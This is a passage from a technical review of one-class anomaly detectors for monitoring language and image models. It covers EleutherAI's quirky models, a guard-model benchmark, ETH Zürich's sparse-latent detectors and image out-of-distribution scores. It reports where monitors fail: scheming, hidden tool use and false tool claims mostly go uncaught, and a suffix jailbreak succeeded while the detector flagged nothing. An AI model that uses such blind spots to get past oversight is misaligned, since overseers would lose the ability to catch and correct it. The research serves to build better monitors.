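The science questions were unintentionally imbalanced, with "true" the right answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" the right answer to over 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted on the easy questions could therefore mistake Alice's correct "false" for the anomaly. The city populations data had the same imbalance, but detectors on Mistral still did well on it.

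The results on Llama are more worrying because it is the more capable model. They are partly explained by its behaviour changing less between the two groups of names. EleutherAI measured this "quirkiness" by how much the name shifted the model's answers towards Bob's. Quirkiness correlated with the AUROC of the raw Mahalanobis distance at 0.75 on Llama, but only 0.15 on Mistral. Llama was clearly quirky on sentiment, yet the raw Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.541 there. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these detectors would not reliably catch.

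Unlabelled test data improved detection. The quantum entropy score, which uses it, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task it reached 0.975, compared with the 0.760 in the table. The raw activations for that task evidently contained most of the information a detector needed, but the trusted data alone wasn't enough to identify it. However, the quirky models have only one type of anomaly, and EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type.

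The features closest to Christiano's idea were estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affects the final answer. Johnston and colleagues computed them by attribution patching, which quickly approximates the effect of replacing a head's output with, for example, its average. These features sometimes worked where raw activations failed. On natural language inference in Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on them and 0.513 on raw activations. Their AUROCs correlated at only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, so they may provide more independent information than SAE latents do.

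However, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no method based on attribution patching reliably beat baselines that use only activations. Simply joining attribution features with activations did not improve detection either. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors might be useful as weak signals when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. EleutherAI stopped prioritizing the work.

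### The distance between the two contexts

One measurement predicted success better than quirkiness did. For each task and layer, EleutherAI computed

*S* = ‖**μ**_Alice − **μ**_Bob‖² / Tr(*C*)

where **μ**_Alice and **μ**_Bob are the centroids, meaning the average activations on Alice and Bob test prompts. *C* is the covariance matrix of all the test activations together, and its trace, Tr(*C*), is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. *S* therefore compares the gap between the two groups with the overall spread of the data. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

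A gap between two groups can be too small for a one-class detector but large enough for a probe. As a simplified example, suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently within each group with a standard deviation of 1, and the centroids are 6.4 apart. Then *S* is about 6.4²/4,096 = 0.01. A probe trained with labels would still separate the groups almost perfectly, because the centroids are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them.

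The Mahalanobis distance instead adds up squared deviations in every direction. For Alice's prompts, the sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. Bob's offset raises the mean by only 41, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. If *S* is 0.1, the offset raises the mean by about 410, which gives an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the close match with the observed thresholds is partly luck.

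That unevenness may also explain why EleutherAI found three cases on Mistral where detection worked fairly well despite a low *S*. If the two groups differ along a direction in which normal data hardly varies, the gap between them is small compared with the total variance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

Sparse features could in principle help when *S* is low. If Bob's prompts activated a latent that never fires on trusted data, the never-seen count would register it without adding noise from thousands of other directions. But each latent depends on a weighted sum of the raw activations, so if the two contexts lie close together, most latents have almost the same value in both. Only a latent that points along the difference can reveal the change, and without one, re-expressing the activations in the SAE's basis helps little.

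Computing *S* requires labelled Bob prompts, so nobody can use it to check a detector before deployment. EleutherAI tried a substitute that needs no labels, the variance of the model's output scores, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in *S*.

### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

A newer benchmark covers more realistic misbehaviour but doesn't test SAE features. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, leaving seven types of failure out of its training data. They then test whether adding an anomaly detector to this guard model helps to catch those failures. The detectors use disagreement between several guard models, perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text), the Mahalanobis distance on raw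 activations, or a prompted model's estimate of its uncertainty.

The combined monitor is partly supervised and partly one-class. The guard model is trained on labelled examples of other failures, while the Mahalanobis detector is fitted only on safe conversations. The detector uses activations from the guard model as it processes the conversation, not from the assistant that wrote the replies. It can therefore flag an unusual conversation, but it has no access to the internal computation that produced the assistant's answer.

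The table gives the share of bad conversations caught when the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe ones. The guard model is a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Guard model | Guard model and Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| False claims about tools or their results | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
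| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Failures of the kinds used in training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| **Average of all eight rows** | **38.8%** | **44.8%** |

For the seven unforeseen types alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming, while tool-related deception and insecure code remain almost undetected. Adding perplexity as well raises the average across all eight sets to 45.7%. With Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model plus both detectors averaged 36.7% on the same eight sets, about the same as the 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

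How much the Mahalanobis distance helped depended heavily on the representation. On the last-token activations of the original Gemma model, before guard training, it raised the eight-row average only from 38.8% to 39.4%. Training with labels apparently made unfamiliar failures stand out more in the activations. An SAE changes the representation without labels, so the obvious next test is to replace the raw activations with SAE latents and leave the rest of the benchmark unchanged.

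The benchmark also tests unfamiliar but harmless inputs, using conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector added it flagged 98.4%. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7.6% by adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defines normal behaviour, and the eight-row average stayed at 44.8%. This fix needs few examples, but a developer can apply it only after finding out which harmless inputs cause false alarms.

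## Harmful outputs in six chat models, detected from safe data alone

EleutherAI found a tie between sparse latents and raw activations, but nearly all of its tasks were too easy or too hard to separate them. Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested one-class detectors on six chat models, where most scores fell between those extremes and the tests could show a difference. They make the most direct argument so far for looking for anomalies among an SAE's latents. Yet on the five larger models, their better sparse detector had an average AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.903 for a Gaussian mixture model on raw activations.

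### Local sparsity

Irrelevant differences in thousands of coordinates can hide a relevant one. An SAE with 16,384 latents seems to make this problem worse.

It need not, if only a few latents matter for any given kind of input. Chen and colleagues call this property local sparsity. Take an input *x* and all the safe inputs *x*′ whose latent activations lie within some distance of it. Let φ(*x*′) be the set of latents active on *x*′. The data is locally sparse if the union of these sets is, on average, still much smaller than the dictionary:

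*s*_loc = average over *x* of |⋃ φ(*x*′)| ≪ 16,384

Ordinary sparsity doesn't guarantee this. A hundred neighbours with 100 active latents each could activate up to 10,000 different latents between them. But if they are all answers to questions about Python code, they may share most of their latents, so the union may contain only a few hundred.

The idea comes from *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the ETH study. The paper used embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text, and an SAE with 4,096 latents, 16 of which are active at a time. It found that a point and its near neighbours mostly activate the same latents.

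For chat models, the ETH team counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance) account for 90% of the variance among a cluster's most frequent latents. The median per cluster was between 17.5 and 40.5, depending on the model, which is a tiny fraction of 16,384. But on three of the models, the count for the latents of all the safe data together was only 43 to 78, so the data was already fairly low-dimensional before clustering. The team measured only latents, so these counts can't show that the SAE is responsible for the low dimensionality, and raw activations might be just as compact.

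### The two detectors

FREQMASK-KM involves no training beyond the SAE itself:

1. Run the encoder on every safe activation to get its latents **z**.
2. Group the results into clusters with *K*-means, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points.
3. Count how often each latent is active on safe data and keep the *k* most frequent. This set, the mask *M*, is the same for every cluster.
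4. For a new input, find the nearest centre **μ** by Euclidean distance over all the latents.
5. Add up the absolute differences from that centre over the latents in the mask: *s* = Σ_{*j*∈*M*} |*z*ⱼ − μⱼ|.

Suppose an SAE has only four latents, for code, politeness, arithmetic and poisons. The safe data forms two clusters, coding answers with their centre at (4, 2, 0, 0) and arithmetic answers with theirs at (0, 2, 3, 0). The poison latent is almost never active on safe data, so a mask with *k* = 3 leaves it out. An answer with latents (3.5, 0.5, 0, 6) is closer to the coding centre, at a distance of 6.2 compared with 7.7, and its score is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.0. Without the mask, the score would be 8.0. The mask removes the most obvious warning sign, and most of the remaining score comes from the answer's low politeness.

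In the real experiments too, the signal comes from familiar latents, which unsafe answers activate more strongly or more weakly than safe answers do. Within each cluster, Chen and colleagues compared the masked latents active on most safe inputs with those active on most unsafe inputs. The median overlap (shared latents as a fraction of all latents in either group) was at least 0.94 on all six models. EleutherAI instead counts never-seen latents, which the mask would hide from FREQMASK-KM even if unsafe answers activated them.

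LEARNEDMASK-LORA also begins with clusters but scores an input by its reconstruction residual. For each cluster, it learns which latents to keep for rebuilding the cluster's activations, with a penalty on the number kept. It then corrects the encoder and decoder for that cluster with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a change to the weights that has few free parameters because its matrices have a rank of only 2 to 8. A new input goes to its nearest cluster, and a large residual means that the cluster's latents can't represent it well. The team also whitens the residual, rescaling it so that its spread on safe data is about equal in every direction.

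### Three kinds of harmful output

The models are Qwen2 1.5B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-oss 20B and Gemma 4 26B. Each detector reads the last token of the model's answer, at one layer between 20 and 30. Its result can therefore reflect the whole answer, but it can flag harmful output only after the model has finished writing.

The safe data consists of about 206,000 answers per model. They cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and everyday instructions, and include the harmless part of the three benchmarks that supply the unsafe data. Including that part was a good precaution because it prevents a detector from succeeding just by recognising which benchmark a prompt came from. The team fitted the detectors on 80% of the safe data and kept the rest for testing.

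About 314,000 unsafe examples per model come from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench, with jailbreaks from eight attack algorithms. A correct refusal counts as safe for HarmBench, but the labels for the other two apparently come from the dataset, so a refusal of a BeaverTails request may count as unsafe.

The table averages Chen and colleagues' results over the five larger models. The last column gives the number of harmful exchanges caught out of 100 when the threshold flags 5% of safe ones.

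| Detector | Input | AUROC | Caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | SAE latents | 0.909 | 62 |
| FREQMASK-KM | SAE latents | 0.904 | 47 |
| Gaussian mixture model | Raw activations | 0.903 | 61 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.893 | 48 |
| One-class SVM | Raw activations | 0.858 | 44 |
| CVDD | Raw activations | 0.692 | 38 |
| Deep SVDD | Raw activations | 0.491 | 6 |
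| Linear probe, trained with labels | SAE latents | 0.986 | 94 |
| Linear probe, trained with labels | Raw activations | 0.978 | 85 |

At the 5% threshold, the top four one-class detectors form two pairs, each with one sparse and one raw-activation detector. Neither type is consistently better across models. A sparse detector has the best AUROC on Ministral, Llama 3 and Gemma (by 0.003 on Gemma), while the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) leads on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. At the 5% threshold, a raw-activation detector comes first on three of the five models.

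Suppose a service handles 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. At a 5% false-positive rate, any detector would give reviewers 4,995 false alarms to read. FREQMASK-KM would catch 47 of the harmful exchanges and miss 53, so about one alarm in 107 would be real. LEARNEDMASK-LORA would miss 38, and about one in 82 of its alarms would be real. With the better supervised probe, about one in 54 would be real.

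The supervised probe on latents had an AUROC between 0.972 and 0.993 on the larger models and 0.982 on Qwen2 1.5B, where no one-class detector reached 0.80. The ETH team takes the one-class result as a sign that the small model's representations are poor, but the probe's success means that the activations contain the information and that safe data alone wasn't enough to find it.

The results for the two supervised probes in the table also seem to contradict most of the earlier comparisons with labels. The probe on latents caught 94 of 100 and the one on raw activations caught 85, although a small neural network on raw activations also caught 94. The training details seem to matter too, because the probe on latents caught only 79 without its constant term. The paper doesn't report whether the raw-activation probe had a constant term, so the lack of one may have lowered its result as well.

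### How much the SAE contributes

Chen and colleagues' main evidence for the SAE comes from changing one part of a detector. CVDD, which measures the distance to the nearest of several centres, averaged 0.692 on raw activations. When the team applied the same kind of distance to the output of the SAE's encoder, the average rose to 0.806.

Switching CVDD from raw activations to SAE features also removed the small neural network that ordinary CVDD applies to the activations. Deep SVDD, which trains a similar network, did no better than guessing, so the network may be why ordinary CVDD scored lower. The SAE version's score of 0.806 is still well below that of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses raw activations and no clusters.

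An obvious control is to run *K*-means directly on raw activations, without training a network. It should include a version on whitened activations, because otherwise a few directions with enormous variance could determine which centre is nearest. Distance to a centre in whitened space is a Mahalanobis distance, so this version would combine the correct scaling of the Mahalanobis distance with the separate groups of the GMM, the two raw-activation methods that already did well.

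Another control would keep the large number of thresholded coordinates but remove what the SAE learned. The simplest version multiplies the activation by a random matrix and sets negative results to zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more careful version that freezes the encoder's weights at random values and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder. If FREQMASK-KM worked as well on those coordinates, the learned concepts would be irrelevant to its performance. This is plausible because partly random SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on sparse probing.

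The FREQMASK-KM result counts more directly against the emphasis on *local* sparsity. Choosing a separate mask for each cluster should help if the relevant latents differ from cluster to cluster, but it lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. LEARNEDMASK-LORA uses separate masks successfully, but it also has a different score and, on most models, separate adapters, so its success can't be credited to the masks alone.

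Chen and colleagues argue that any successful detector must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. This is hard to test, because almost any detector's success could count as support. The Mahalanobis distance is hard to reconcile with the claim, since it uses one mean and one covariance matrix for all the safe data and still comes within 0.016 of the best result.

The single mask clearly helps on two models. Without it, AUROC falls from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma. On the other four, it changes AUROC by at most 0.014. The team gives a mathematical example of how a mask can help. One latent has a value between 1 and 2 on safe inputs and between 3 and 4 on unsafe ones. Another *D* latents are noise, each active with probability 1/√*D* at a strength of *D*^(−1/8), regardless of the input.

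With *D* = 16,384, about 128 noise latents are active at any time, each with a value of about 0.3. A mask that keeps only the most frequently active latent separates safe from unsafe perfectly. Without the mask, the number of active noise latents varies so much that the AUROC is only about 0.65, and it falls towards 0.5 as *D* grows. The noise in this example comes from thousands of rarely active latents, which raw activations don't have. On GPT-oss and Gemma, the mask may therefore be removing noise that the large dictionary added.

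The paper's theorem bounds how often a detector fitted on a finite sample would classify a safe input differently from the same detector fitted on unlimited safe data, so it can't show whether sparse latents separate safe from unsafe inputs. The bound also includes the *K*-means error as an unknown quantity. It requires an SAE fitted on separate data, but the experiments used the same pool of safe data for the SAE and the detector.

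Chen and colleagues claim only that the active latents vary by neighbourhood and that this makes detection feasible among 16,384 of them. They don't claim that SAE features are a good representation. The results seem to support feasibility, but they give little reason to use the latents if the raw activations are available.

### Settings that safe data can't determine

The team's use of unsafe examples to choose settings matters more for some detectors than for others.

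FREQMASK-KM is sensitive to both of its settings, the number of clusters and the number of latents in the mask. On Ministral, it had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100, and the team has no explanation for the peak. When the mask grew from 50 latents to 200, AUROC rose from 0.378 to 0.915 on Qwen3 but fell from 0.820 to 0.549 on Gemma. A developer with only safe data would have no reason to prefer the settings that work.

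The choice of whether to use LoRA adapters matters about as much. The team switched them off for GPT-oss and Qwen2 1.5B after seeing that they hurt detection there. LEARNEDMASK-LORA would average 0.889 with adapters on all five larger models and 0.858 with adapters on none. Both averages are below that of the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance has only one important setting, the constant that makes the covariance matrix invertible. The same value worked best on all six models, so a developer could probably have fixed it in advance. The team did tune the number of groups in the GMM, so it shares some of the sparse detectors' advantage.

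The scores also depend on the choice of SAE and layer. On Llama 3, FREQMASK-KM scored between 0.858 and 0.910 with three SAEs that differed in the strength of their sparsity penalty. It scored 0.936 with a fourth, which had a different penalty again but had also trained for half as long. When the team trained a fresh SAE at each of several layers and tested against HarmBench attacks, Llama 3 scored 0.799 at layer 24, 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.785 at layer 28. The team had chosen layer 25 without looking at AUROC, so its high score was luck. On Gemma, the chosen layer scored 0.828 while a shallower one scored 0.963. These gaps are much larger than the differences of 0.001 and 0.006 between the sparse detectors and the GMM.

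The error bars aren't very informative. Five runs of FREQMASK-KM with different random seeds gave the same AUROC to three decimal places. That is odd for a method whose clusters start from random points and whose score on Ministral can change by 0.15 depending on the number of clusters. The runs may all have ended up with the same clustering.

### Attacks of a new kind

Chen and colleagues also tested FREQMASK-KM against an attack that adjusts a string of text at the end of the prompt until the model complies. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with Llama 3 and on 47 of 50 with Qwen2 1.5B, and FREQMASK-KM flagged none of them.

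The team concludes that it can't claim robustness against attackers who adapt to the detector, and claims only to detect new attacks that don't adapt. But this attack didn't use the detector's score. It targeted only the model's tendency to refuse, and the detector still classified the answers as normal. The test is small, with 50 requests and two models, but it is also evidence against the narrower claim.

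The unsafe benchmarks may also be less novel to the chat models than the one-class setup suggests. Feng and colleagues restrict the training data in their own benchmark because developers have trained off-the-shelf models on vast safety datasets, so failures unfamiliar to those models are hard to find. The ETH detectors were trained without unsafe labels, but the chat models they monitored had probably been trained on many, and that training may make harmful answers stand out.

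### Harmless conversations of a new kind

Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector had flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili. To test whether sparse latents have the same weakness, Chen and colleagues added two harmless sources that were absent from the safe training data. The first is HellaSwag, with 10,042 examples in which the task is to find the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. The second is a set of 43,835 ordinary requests for help from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant.

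FREQMASK-KM performed badly on both sources, though neither is unusual. Its AUROC for distinguishing harmful answers from all the harmless ones, familiar and new, ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models and was below 0.5 on three. On those three, a randomly chosen harmful answer looked more normal than a randomly chosen harmless one more often than not. At the threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless answers, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones.

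FREQMASK-KM on Qwen3 flagged 83.2% of the harmless traffic from these sources. If a tenth of the harmless traffic in the service with 100,000 exchanges came from similar sources, the service would have about 12,800 false alarms instead of 4,995. An operator might raise the threshold, but the team warns that the detector would then catch fewer harmful answers too.

This weakness may not affect every detector fitted on safe data. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) model acceptable prompts in a semantic space and flag prompts that deviate strongly from them. They report that a detector trained only on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages without retraining. On 18 benchmarks, some of which test for over-refusal, they report false-positive rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. Their detector judges prompts, while the ETH detectors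 judge finished answers, so the results aren't directly comparable. Their results still make it doubtful that good one-class detection depends on sparse latents.

### Calibration with a few thousand labels

Chen and colleagues found a correction that works well but needs labels. It relies partly on the fact that the same score means different things in different clusters. On Llama 3, a single threshold that flags 5% of safe answers overall flags none in 71 of the 98 clusters and more than half in 7 others.

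Unsafe answers and unfamiliar harmless answers collect in different clusters. Depending on the model, 2 to 9 clusters hold half of the unsafe answers, and 1 to 3 hold half of the unfamiliar harmless ones. These two groups don't overlap on any of the six models.

The team therefore replaces the score *s* of an input in cluster *c* with

*g* = *a*_c *s* + *b*_c

and fits *a*_c and *b*_c by logistic regression on labelled examples. Applying one pair of values to every cluster would change nothing, because the inputs would stay in the same order. Separate values can move a whole cluster of harmless answers down and a cluster of harmful ones up. A cluster with few labels gets values close to those fitted on all the data together, and a cluster with none gets exactly those values. A negative *a*_c is possible too, for clusters in which harmful answers lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

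The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six models when the team used 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless examples as labeled data.

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe answers caught | New harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM, uncalibrated | 0.265–0.750 | 0–30% | 12–92% |
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.962–0.986 | 68–98% | 0.2–4.1% |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.976–0.990 | 84–98% | 0–0.7% |
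| Gaussian mixture model | 0.901–0.985 | 40–89% | 0.1–6.8% |
| Supervised probe | 0.953–0.981 | 80–95% | 1.7–7.0% |

These results are the study's best evidence for sparse features. LEARNEDMASK-LORA has a higher AUROC than the calibrated GMM on five of the six models, and it catches 94% of unsafe answers on average, compared with 71% for the GMM. Having too few groups to calibrate doesn't obviously explain the GMM's results, since it did at least as well on the three models where it had 10 groups as on those where it had 50 or 100. For the hypothetical service on Qwen3, calibrated FREQMASK-KM flags only 0.3% of the new harmless exchanges, which reduces false alarms from 12,800 to about 4,500.

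The uncalibrated row makes the improvement look larger than it probably is. In that row, the detector catches 0.0% of unsafe answers on Qwen3, but in the main results the same detector catches 42.9%, also at a 5% false-positive rate on familiar safe answers. The main results weight the three kinds of harm equally, while the calibration test pools all the examples, so the largest category counts most. This difference in weighting could explain the whole gap only if two of the three categories together contained less than 1% of the unsafe examples, which seems unlikely.

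One per cent is also a large number of labels here. The unsafe pool has about 314,000 examples, so the calibration uses roughly 3,100 unsafe labels and 540 from the new harmless sources. Google DeepMind trained its near-perfect dense probe on 4,046 examples in total. A developer with this many labels no longer has a one-class problem, and the natural comparison is a dense probe trained on raw activations with the same labels.

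LEARNEDMASK-LORA beats the listed supervised probe on all six models, and FREQMASK-KM beats it on four. Chen and colleagues don't say which labels that probe was trained on. If it was the probe from their main experiment, it had many more unsafe labels than the calibrated detectors but, unlike them, no examples from the two new harmless sources. Its false alarms on those sources would then be unsurprising. If it was trained on the same 1% sample, the comparison is fair, and the clusters do help the detectors make better use of a few thousand labels.

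It is also unclear how much the anomaly score adds after calibration. Because harmful and unfamiliar harmless answers fall in different clusters, a table that lists each cluster as safe or unsafe might do nearly as well without any distance measurement. The team proves that the best rule using both the cluster and the score is at least as good as the best rule using the cluster alone, but doesn't measure the difference.

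Calibration still helps with fewer labels, though less. With around ten labelled examples, FREQMASK-KM had an AUROC between 0.730 and 0.892 and LEARNEDMASK-LORA between 0.645 and 0.824, both better than without calibration on every model. All these labels came from the same two harmless sources used in the test, so a third, unfamiliar source could cause many new false alarms until someone noticed and labelled some examples.

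## Sparse features and established anomaly scores in image models

Chen and colleagues had to assemble their own test data and tune their own baselines. Researchers who study image classifiers already share a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs and many published anomaly scores, so image models provide a second check on whether sparse features help a detector trained only on normal data. In 2026, two groups built such detectors from SAE latents. Both outperformed most older scores on average, but on anomalies that resemble normal images, neither did clearly better than a Mahalanobis distance on rescaled raw activations.

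### Near and far anomalies

Both groups used the ImageNet tests from version 1.5 of the benchmark introduced in *OpenOOD* (2022). The normal data is ImageNet-1K, about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the anomalies are images that belong to none of those classes. Near anomalies (SSB-hard and NINCO) differ from normal images only in what they depict, while far anomalies (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) also come from an obviously different domain. NINCO is the cleanest set. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced it, found that most of the others include some images of ImageNet classes.

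The papers report the share of anomalies that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal images. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the TPR at 5% FPR.

One common baseline, the energy score, uses only the classifier's outputs:

*s* = −log Σ_c exp(*o*_c)

where *o*_c is the output for class *c* before the classifier converts its outputs to probabilities. If no class has a high output, the sum is small and the score is high. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's activation to the *K*-th closest activation in the training data. The Mahalanobis score for images uses a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix, and measures the distance to the nearest mean. It often misses near anomalies, so *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian that describes all the classes together.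 None of these scores needs examples of anomalies, but the classifier and the class means do depend on labels for the normal images.

The raw-activation baselines have improved recently. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths of activation vectors vary far more than a Gaussian model allows. In some models, the detector rated images with short activations as normal regardless of their content, and could do so even for a plain black image. Dividing each activation by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance largely fixes this. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models, it reduced the share of missed anomalies from 42.5% to 34.9%. Dividing by length can affect the full Mahalanobis distance because it isn't a linear change of coordinates. *MahaVar* (2026) reports further gains on every near set by also using how much an image's distances to the classes vary.

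### Comparing an image with the latent profile of its class

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) worked mainly with ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits an image into patches and gathers information about the whole image in one extra token. They trained a top-*k* SAE on that token's 768 values, with 7,680 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

For each class, they average the latents over the training images and keep the 15% with the highest averages. When a new image arrives, the classifier predicts a class, and the detector compares the image's activations on that class's latents with the class averages. It rescales both lists to sum to 1 and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

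*s* = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ)

where *P* comes from the image and *Q* from the class. Suppose a class has three such latents with averages 6, 3 and 1, so that *Q* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An image with activations (2, 2, 2) scores 0.24. An image with (3, 1.5, 0.5) scores 0, although every latent is only half as active as usual. Oh and colleagues had found that anomalies activate the latents of their predicted class both more weakly and more evenly than normal images do. Their score can detect the evenness, but rescaling removes any overall weakness.

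The table gives their results on ViT-B/16. The last two rows use Müller and Hein's rescaled activations.

| Score | AUROC, near | Caught, near | AUROC, far | Caught, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.624 | 7% | 0.790 | 15% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.741 | 30% | 0.908 | 68% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.790 | 34% | 0.926 | 70% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.801 | 35% | 0.926 | 71% |
| **Profile of SAE latents** | 0.790 | 35% | 0.928 | 75% |
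| Mahalanobis, rescaled | 0.813 | 36% | 0.936 | 77% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, rescaled | 0.817 | 36% | 0.930 | 75% |

Excluding the last two rows, the SAE score catches the most anomalies overall, 59.0% compared with 56.6% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Nearly all of that lead comes from far anomalies. On NINCO, the SAE score catches 52%, slightly fewer than the relative Mahalanobis distance's 54%.

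Both rescaled baselines, which appear only in the paper's supplement, have higher average AUROCs than the SAE score. They also catch slightly more anomalies (60.5% and 59.7%), but this difference is too small to mean much. In a later paper, two of the same authors report 58.8% for the rescaled Mahalanobis distance on what is apparently the same model.

The tuning favoured the SAE, because Oh and colleagues tried 12 combinations of dictionary size and *k* on the benchmark and kept the one that caught the most anomalies, whereas the Mahalanobis distance has no settings to tune. The AUROC hardly changed between combinations, so the choice matters mainly for the SAE's small lead in anomalies caught. That lead almost disappears on Swin-T, another image transformer, where the SAE score caught 56.4% of anomalies and the relative Mahalanobis distance caught 56.1%. When the normal data came from CIFAR-100,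 a collection of images in 100 classes, even nearest neighbours did slightly better than the SAE score on both measures.

When Oh and colleagues scored the same latents with Euclidean distance or cosine similarity instead of the divergence, the average AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.853 and 0.814 respectively. The plain Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had 0.872, so the latents did better only with the divergence. It is unclear whether the divergence needs sparse latents, because the team didn't test it on dense non-negative features, such as the encoder's output before it discards all but the top 128 values. The SAE's training data was also normalised, which may account for some of its lead over the unscaled Mahalanobis distance.

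### Adding information from earlier layers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on four layers each of ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. At each layer, their detector measures the cosine similarity between an image's latents **z** and the average latents **μ** of its predicted class. It then averages over the layers. Written so that a higher score is more suspicious, this is

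*s* = 1 − ¼ Σ_l cos(**z**_l, **μ**_l)

The tests used the standard five image sets and three unusual ones: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and medical images of COVID-19 patients. On ViT-B/16, the SAE score averaged an AUROC of 0.924 over all eight sets, compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.874 for nearest neighbours and 0.708 for energy. The SAE score caught 74% of anomalies, while the other three caught 65%, 63% and 10%, respectively.

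The three added sets contribute a lot to this lead because they are very unlike ImageNet and the SAE score is close to perfect on them. On the near sets, the SAE score only ties with the relative Mahalanobis distance. Both have an AUROC of 0.80 and catch about 34% of anomalies. On ResNet-50's near sets, the SAE score is clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 and 26% of anomalies caught, compared with 0.77 and 34% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. The energy score, which needs no access to internal activations, also does better than the SAE score there, with an AUROC of 0.76 and 31% caught.

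Karmacharya and colleagues also left out the rescaled Mahalanobis distance, although Müller and Hein had published it the year before. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results for it on the same architecture. The two papers' figures for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance agree closely, so it is reasonable to compare their results. The table gives AUROCs on ViT-B/16, with Shin and Kim's figures in the last column.

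| Test set | SAE latents, four layers | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.726 | 0.649 | 0.713 | 0.726 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.864 | 0.872 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.964 | 0.913 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Textures (far) | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.929 | 0.896 | 0.923 | 0.927 |

The SAE score and the rescaled Mahalanobis distance perform almost equally on every set except Textures. Karmacharya and colleagues found that Textures is easier to separate from ImageNet at earlier layers, which the Mahalanobis score doesn't use. The SAE score's gain on Textures may therefore come from its extra layers rather than from sparsity.

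Their ablation also supports this, since nearest neighbours gained even more from the extra layers than the SAE score did. Karmacharya and colleagues respond that the SAE score is still better in absolute terms, but they cite their main results, where the nearest-neighbour score apparently uses only the final layer. Their argument about efficiency is stronger, because the SAE detector stores one average per class and layer, about 8 million numbers, whereas nearest neighbours has to keep and search a large set of training activations. However, class means and a covariance matrix take up even less space.

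Detection also improved as the SAEs became less sparse, and levelled off only beyond 448 active latents. The final ViT detector has 2,048 latents at each layer, with 384 of them active at the two later layers. Kantamneni and colleagues saw the same trend in probes on language models. The trend suggests that sparsity contributes little to the detector's performance. Cosine similarity could explain some of the gain, because it ignores vector length and so avoids the problem that Müller and Hein found. A control using cosine similarity to class means on raw activations, at the same four layers, would separate these effects.

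### Replacing the SAE with other directions

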